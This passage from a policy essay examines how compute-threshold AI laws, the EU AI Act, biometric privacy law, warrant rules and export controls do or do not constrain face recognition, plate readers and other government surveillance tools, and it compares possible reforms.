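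California's legislature acknowledged in its findings that foundation models that are developed by smaller companies or are behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and may then need another law. This finding is limited to foundation models, so it does not cover face matchers. From January 2027, the state's technology department must recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, but the purpose of this review is to keep the law aimed at the frontier.

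The legislature wrote SB 53 because it was worried about hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, and it wanted the companies closest to those dangers to be more open about them. The law was never meant to control how the police use cameras, so it would be unfair to call that omission a drafting mistake.

### New York and the federal government

New York's RAISE Act has a similar design. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million. It defined "critical harm" as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm had to come either from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model that did something criminal without meaningful human intervention.

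That version did not require a model to be general, so it could have covered a single-task model that was large enough. None of the tools in the table above is close to that size. That version also covered some smaller models made by distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with the legislature on amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

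The US executive order of June 2026 also focuses on the most capable models. According to an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, it called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before their release. The order does not require a licence. However officials choose these models, early access is poorly suited to tools like plate readers, which have been on sale for decades.

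### The former threshold for biological models

One US rule did cover specialised models. In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed an executive order that required developers to report to the government on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower. Developers of models above either threshold had to describe their training plans, security measures and safety test results.

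The lower biological threshold covered ESM3, a protein model released in 2024. Training it took about 10²⁴ FLOP, ten times that threshold but only a hundredth of the general one. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before anyone could learn much about how well the rule worked. California's law has no separate threshold for biological models.

The biological threshold shows that lawmakers can write a compute rule for a specialised field if they name the type of data and choose a suitable number. This approach would be hard to copy for surveillance. Few organisations train large biological models because they are so expensive, whereas a single H100 running at half its top speed could do the ArcFace calculation in less than four hours for about $8. Even in biology, the threshold would have missed the many tools that need only modest computing power.

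### The argument over compute thresholds

The computer scientist Sara Hooker made the best-known case against these rules in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). Hooker argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Smaller models keep outperforming older, larger ones, and developers can improve a model after training by giving it tools or more time to work on each answer. A fixed compute threshold will therefore miss a growing number of dangerous models. Hooker suggested thresholds that change with the technology, combined with other measures of risk.

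If the compute needed for a given ability halved every year, to take an illustrative rate, an ability that took 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025 would take about 3 × 10²⁴ by 2030, below even the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Distillation makes the problem worse, because the Commission's guidelines let a developer leave out the compute that went into the stronger model. The developer can therefore give a small model much of a large one's ability while reporting only a fraction of the compute behind it.

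Newsom made a related objection in September 2024, when he vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and stricter California bill that also used a threshold of 10²⁶. In his veto message, he warned that "smaller, specialized models" might be as dangerous as the ones the bill covered, or more so. He thought the bill could give the public a false sense of security, and criticised it for ignoring whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data. These points apply well to police databases. However, the bill he signed a year later also covers only models above 10²⁶, regardless of where they are used. Its main advantage over the vetoed bill is that it places fewer demands on developers, so a badly placed threshold does them less harm.

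In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended compute thresholds only as a first filter. They argued that compute is the best measure available for this purpose because regulators can measure it early and cheaply, and because a threshold leaves most developers alone. In their view, a model that exceeds the threshold should get a closer look, and the results should determine which safeguards it needs. Stephen Casper and co-authors also treated thresholds as a first filter in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025), and proposed accounting rules that would make it harder for companies to stay under a threshold by leaving out some of their costs or compute.

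This defence answers much of Hooker's criticism for general-purpose models. A first filter can flag some harmless models, since the closer look will clear them, and regulators can lower the threshold as training becomes more efficient. Missing a harmful model is more serious, because a model below the threshold never gets the closer look.

Changing the compute threshold would not help much with narrow tools, because their danger has little to do with compute. Training the ArcFace face-recognition network takes the same 6.7 × 10¹⁸ operations whether it is later used to sort holiday photographs or to search for protesters.

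## Which laws reach narrow tools, and what do they leave out?

The same software can search for protesters or sort a photo album, so a law that treats these uses differently has to regulate how people use the software, what data they collect or whom they sell to. All three kinds of law exist, and some are much older than the rules for frontier models. These laws have cost companies a lot of money but have done far less to restrain governments.

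### What the EU AI Act bans

Since 2 February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned some uses of AI regardless of the size of the model. One ban covers AI systems that build face recognition databases by "untargeted scraping", or copying as many face pictures as possible from the internet or CCTV without looking for anyone in particular. Police are not exempt, but according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the ban does not cover collecting pictures of specific people or voice recordings, and it does not seem to stop police from searching a database that somebody scraped earlier.

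Another ban covers live face recognition by police. It applies only if the system identifies people at a distance, without significant delay, in a place open to the public and for law enforcement. It doesn't cover a shop that scans customers for known thieves for its own purposes. The wording given in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices* also bans only the "use" of live systems, so companies may still make and sell them.

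Police may still use live recognition for three purposes:

- to find missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation
- to prevent an imminent threat to life or a foreseeable terrorist attack
- to find a suspect in a listed crime that carries a maximum sentence of at least four years

A country must first pass a law that allows this. A judge or an independent authority must then approve each use. In an emergency, police can start at once and apply for approval within 24 hours. The Future of Privacy Forum explains that two trained people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it. London's routine deployments, with a watchlist of about 18,000 people, would be hard to fit within these limits.

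Italy is an early test. On 31 July 2026, a European Commission spokesperson warned that using AI to monitor people's daily movements in public was "a clear prohibition" (Eunews, 2026). Four days later, the Italian cabinet approved a decree that allows live facial recognition within limits. The business newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore found the draft unclear about when police could keep images they had collected without authorisation. *Italy switches on real-time facial recognition* (McConvey, 2026) reported that the país had begun live recognition by the start of October. *Då införs AI-ansiktsigenkänning i realtid* (Gräsberg, 2026) reported that police in Malmö, Sweden, were also due to start using it in the autumn.

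### Matching the photographs later

The ban on live face recognition does not apply if police record a crowd and match the faces after a significant delay. CDT Europe (2024), a digital rights group, notes that police mostly use face recognition this way.

The difference between live and later face matching became important in Hungary. In March 2025 its parliament let the authorities use face recognition against people suspected of petty offences, including anyone who attends a banned Pride march. The fine is up to €500, according to eucrim's *Hungary*. An offence punishable only by a fine can't meet the four-year minimum, so live recognition would be illegal. But a Commission spokesperson said the legality of Hungary's use would depend on whether police matched faces live or afterwards, Biometric Update reported. Marchers get the same fine in both cases.

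In ECNL's *Civil society urges the European Commission to uphold the AI Act* (2025), three rights groups asked the Commission to take legal action against Hungary, arguing that the new law does introduce live recognition.

National authorities enforce the bans, and there is little evidence to judge them by so far. Enforcement began only on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026). In May, countries were still choosing their authorities. Most of the governments consulted saw no need to change the list of bans yet, because nobody had much experience of using it.

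### Duties for high-risk systems

The act also regulates, without banning, a list of "high-risk" uses, including face recognition, policing, border control and decisions about public benefits. Developers of these systems will have to manage risks, keep records, test accuracy and make human oversight possible. Organisations that use the systems will also have duties.

These rules were due to start on 2 August 2026. An amending law, which Cooley reports came into force on 27 July, delayed them to 2 December 2027, mainly because technical standards were late. For AI inside regulated products, the new date is 2 August 2028. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one standard by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). The amending law also added bans that took effect on 2 December 2026, including one on non-consensual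 sexual deepfakes.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the EU's high-risk duties are excessive and that delaying them only postpones the problem. That may be right for a small company with a harmless product, but the argument is weaker for software that decides whether a family has to repay a year of benefits.

The Dutch childcare model would probably have counted as high-risk under the EU AI Act. Robodebt probably would not, because the act's definition of AI excludes programs that only carry out rules written entirely by people. Robodebt used such a rule when it divided annual income by 26 to estimate fortnightly income. Much of what investigators found in the Xinjiang app also consisted of rules like this.

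### The exclusion for military and national security uses

The AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, "regardless of the type of entity" that uses them. According to an explanatory passage, a system sold to civilians or police also falls outside the act when somebody uses it for national security. DATUREX, a German data protection firm, reproduces both passages. The exclusion therefore depends on the purpose, so the act can cover a camera for one use and not for another.

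The table shows how the act would treat several ways of using face recognition around a peaceful march.

| Use | Treatment under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Police search live for a kidnapped child thought to be in the crowd | Allowed, if national law permits it and a judge or independent authority approves |
| Police search live for anyone who has committed a petty offence | Banned |
| Police match photographs of the marchers a week later | Allowed, with high-risk duties from December 2027 |
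| A shop on the route checks customers against a list of thieves | Not banned, but high-risk duties and data protection law apply |
| An intelligence service identifies marchers live for national security | Outside the act |

The EU's treaties leave national security to member states, so lawmakers had little choice but to exclude it. An analysis on Verfassungsblog, a legal blog, argues that national security is hard to separate from public security in practice, and that other laws or a future court ruling could limit the exclusion. Until then, a government that describes its opponents as a threat to the nation has a way around the rules. China's government described its campaign in Xinjiang in similar terms.

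### Biometric and data protection law

Older laws regulate the data. Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires private companies to get written consent before collecting a scan of someone's face or fingerprint. People can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless one, without proving any further harm. A company that scanned a million people without asking could owe at least $1 billion. Facebook settled for $650 million in 2021 and Google for $100 million in 2022. Facebook also announced it would delete the face templates of more than a billion users, though the lawsuit was probably not its only reason.

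In 2024 the Illinois legislature limited damages under the state's Biometric Information Privacy Act to one award per person, after a court had counted every scan as a separate violation. The act has never applied to state and local government agencies, or to contractors while they work for them.

Clearview AI, an American company that scraped billions of face pictures and sells searches of them to police, has been the main target of legal action in the United States and Europe. Under a 2022 settlement in Illinois, it stopped selling access to most private companies in the United States and, for five years, to police in Illinois. It could not afford to pay damages in a separate case, so in 2025 a judge approved a settlement that gives the people it scanned a stake of about 23 per cent in the company, which will be worth more if its business grows.

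Between 2022 and 2024, regulators in Italy and France each fined Clearview €20 million and the Dutch regulator fined it €30 million, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. They found that it had no legal basis for collecting the pictures. Clearview maintains that EU law does not apply to it because it does no business in the EU. In 2023, the French regulator fined it another €5.2 million because it had not shown that it had complied. It is uncertain how much of this money, if any, regulators have collected.

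Data protection law has also been applied to the police, in a case that the AI Act's ban on live facial recognition would not have covered. In March 2023, police in Vienna photographed a man at a climate protest and later compared his picture with a database of more than 600,000 faces. They investigated him and then dropped the case. In 2026 the Austrian data protection authority ruled that the search was unlawful because police had relied on a general rule written for fingerprint records. The campaign group epicenter.works, which brought the complaint, argues in *Austrian Data Protection Authority finds police's use of ex post facial recognition* that every search since 2020 on the same basis was also unlawful.

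The ruling limits police, but that limit may not last. Austria's parliament could allow the searches again by passing a clearer law with safeguards. The case also depended on luck, since the man learned of the search only because he asked police what data they held on him.

### Buying what would otherwise need a warrant

In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the US Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to get a long record of someone's movements from their phone company. Phone apps collect similar records, which agencies can buy from data brokers without a warrant. Epstein reports that companies such as Palantir and Babel Street combine bought and public data into large databases for federal agencies.

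Reform has mostly stalled in Congress. In April 2024 the House voted 219 to 199 to require a warrant for such purchases, but the Senate never voted on the bill. States have gone further. Montana restricted purchases by its own agencies in 2025, and by February 2026 the Massachusetts Senate had passed a privacy bill meant to reduce how much data companies hold. States can't forbid federal agencies to buy data, but laws like the Massachusetts bill could reduce how much is for sale.

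### Police cameras in Britain and the United States

Britain has no law specifically on police face recognition. Forces rely on general policing powers and must follow data protection, equality and human rights law. The Home Office opened a consultation on a dedicated law in December 2025 and has since announced plans for stronger rules, but it is paying for more camera vans before parliament has passed any. Even a good law might leave out the intelligence agencies. Privacy International found that Britain exempts them from many of its AI rules.

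In the United States, Bondank (2026), in *The Law Can't Keep Up with Flock's AI Surveillance*, argues that Flock's license plate readers have become a system that can track dissenters and that the law has fallen behind. Some towns have acted on their own. Crow's Nest listed several cases in November 2026: voters in League City, Texas, rejected the cameras; Haverhill, Massachusetts, cancelled its contract; and the council in Edgewood, Kentucky, voted unanimously to remove four devices.

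A town can cancel a Flock contract within weeks, without a new theory of AI risk. But Flock says it serves more than 5,000 communities, so ten cancellations would be about 0.2 per cent of its customers. A driver from Haverhill still passes cameras in other towns. In Excelsior Springs, Missouri, police disclosed that cameras they had covered with bags were still recording drivers.

### Export controls

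Governments can also restrict sales to repressive states. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2021) requires exporters to get a licence for the surveillance equipment it lists, such as devices that intercept phone calls. Exporters also need a licence for unlisted equipment if they know that the buyer intends to use it for internal repression or serious human rights abuses. National authorities decide whether to grant the licences.

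The rules fit face recognition poorly. They define surveillance items as equipment specially designed for covert monitoring, but street cameras are usually in plain view. They also generally exempt software that anyone can download, which would include the published code for ArcFace.

The best evidence on whether export controls constrain surveillance companies comes from the United States. In October 2019 it restricted exports of American technology to 28 Chinese organisations because of abuses in Xinjiang, including the camera maker Hikvision and the face recognition companies SenseTime and Megvii. Hikvision's revenue still rose from about 58 billion yuan in 2019 to 89 billion in 2023. It might have grown faster without the restrictions, but its growth shows that a large surveillance company can survive them when its own government is a major customer. The restrictions also came about three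 years after police in Xinjiang began using their platform.

### When the government is the user

Nearly all these laws are strongest against private companies. A regulator can fine Clearview and a court can order Facebook to pay, but a fine on a police force only moves public money from one budget to another. The AI Act lets each country decide whether its public bodies can be fined.

The exemptions also tend to cover the organisations that can do the most damage. The act excludes national security and military uses, although an interior ministry can detain people and an army can kill them, while a shop that misuses face recognition can only ban them. The ministry that wants a tool often writes the rules for it too. In March 2025 Italy's interior minister assured the senate that scanning faces at football stadiums did not break privacy law. According to IrpiMedia, the ministry suspended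 the scanning a little over two months afterwards, when the country's data protection regulator objected. The August 2026 decree could now supply the missing legal basis.

This case also shows that a regulator can stop a ministry, at least for a year or so. The Italian and Austrian authorities could do this because they were independent of the police and each government had to answer to them.

### Do courts and warrants already limit these tools?

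Supporters of police use have good arguments. Live cameras in London have led to the arrest of people wanted for rape, and few people would object to using them to search for a kidnapped child. While the AI Act was still a proposal, the legal scholar Asress Gikay argued against a complete ban in *Is it necessary for the EU to prohibit the real-time use*. Italy's government points to terrorism, trafficking and missing people, and Il Sole 24 Ore reported its interior minister's promise that "there is no generalised Big Brother". Intelligence services say they can't publish their methods without helping the people they are watching.

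Courts limit some of this surveillance. *Carpenter* protects phone records, and Epstein notes that Massachusetts's highest court had reached a similar result earlier. In Britain, a minister and a senior judge must both approve a warrant to intercept someone's calls.

Warrants work best when police want to search for one person and have to explain why. They protect less against misuse of a database that already holds everybody's movements, because officers can search it without asking anyone. Crow's Nest lists a former deputy sheriff in Florida accused of running more than 100 searches on his wife. Courts also work less well when surveillance is hidden from them or from the public. In November 2026, US senators were still pressing the government to release a secret court's ruling on foreign intelligence surveillance. These protections also depend on independent judges, which the people detained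 in Xinjiang did not have.

### Comparing the remedies

Three kinds of reform would close different gaps. Lawmakers could extend rules on use to cover retrospective searches, simple programs and security agencies. They could set lower compute thresholds for particular fields, as the United States briefly did for biology. Or they could limit how much data anyone collects and keeps.

| Problem | Wider rules on use | Lower thresholds in some fields | Less data collected |
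|---|---|---|---|
| Police match photographs of a protest | A judge could have to approve each search | No effect | Helps, if police must delete most photographs |
| A benefits agency sends out false debts | Helps, if the rules cover simple programs | No effect | Little effect, since the agency needs income records |
| An agency buys people's location records | It could need a warrant | No effect | Large effect, because there is less to buy |
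| A company trains a powerful biological model | Little effect before someone misuses it | Tells regulators who is training it | Little effect |
| An army lets drones choose their targets | Could require human control | No effect | Little effect |

Wider rules on use would cover the most problems, and European countries can adopt some of them without waiting for the EU. EDRi's *How to fight Biometric Mass Surveillance after the AI Act* points out that these countries are already allowed to ban retrospective face recognition by police, or extend limits to private companies. The weakness is enforcement, since such rules work only if someone outside the agency can find out what the agency did.

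Limits on collection depend less on whoever holds the data behaving well. In the invented city, cameras, plate readers and phone records could together locate 79 per cent of residents on a given day. Without the phone records, the figure would fall to 58 per cent (1 − 0.6 × 0.7).

Deleting data quickly can do even more. New Hampshire has required police to delete a plate reading within three minutes unless it matches a vehicle they are looking for, while Flock usually keeps readings for 30 days. A camera that reads 10,000 plates a day would hold about 300,000 readings under Flock's usual period and about 21 under New Hampshire's rule. Under that rule, the camera could still raise an alert for a stolen car, but nobody could use it to retrace a month of driving.

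The drawback is that detectives could not look up which cars had passed a murder scene the night before. Some voters will find that unacceptable, and where courts are independent, a reasonable compromise would be to let police keep the records longer but require a warrant for every search. The stricter rule gives better protection against a change of government, because a new government could repeal it but could not recover the records of journeys that police had already deleted.
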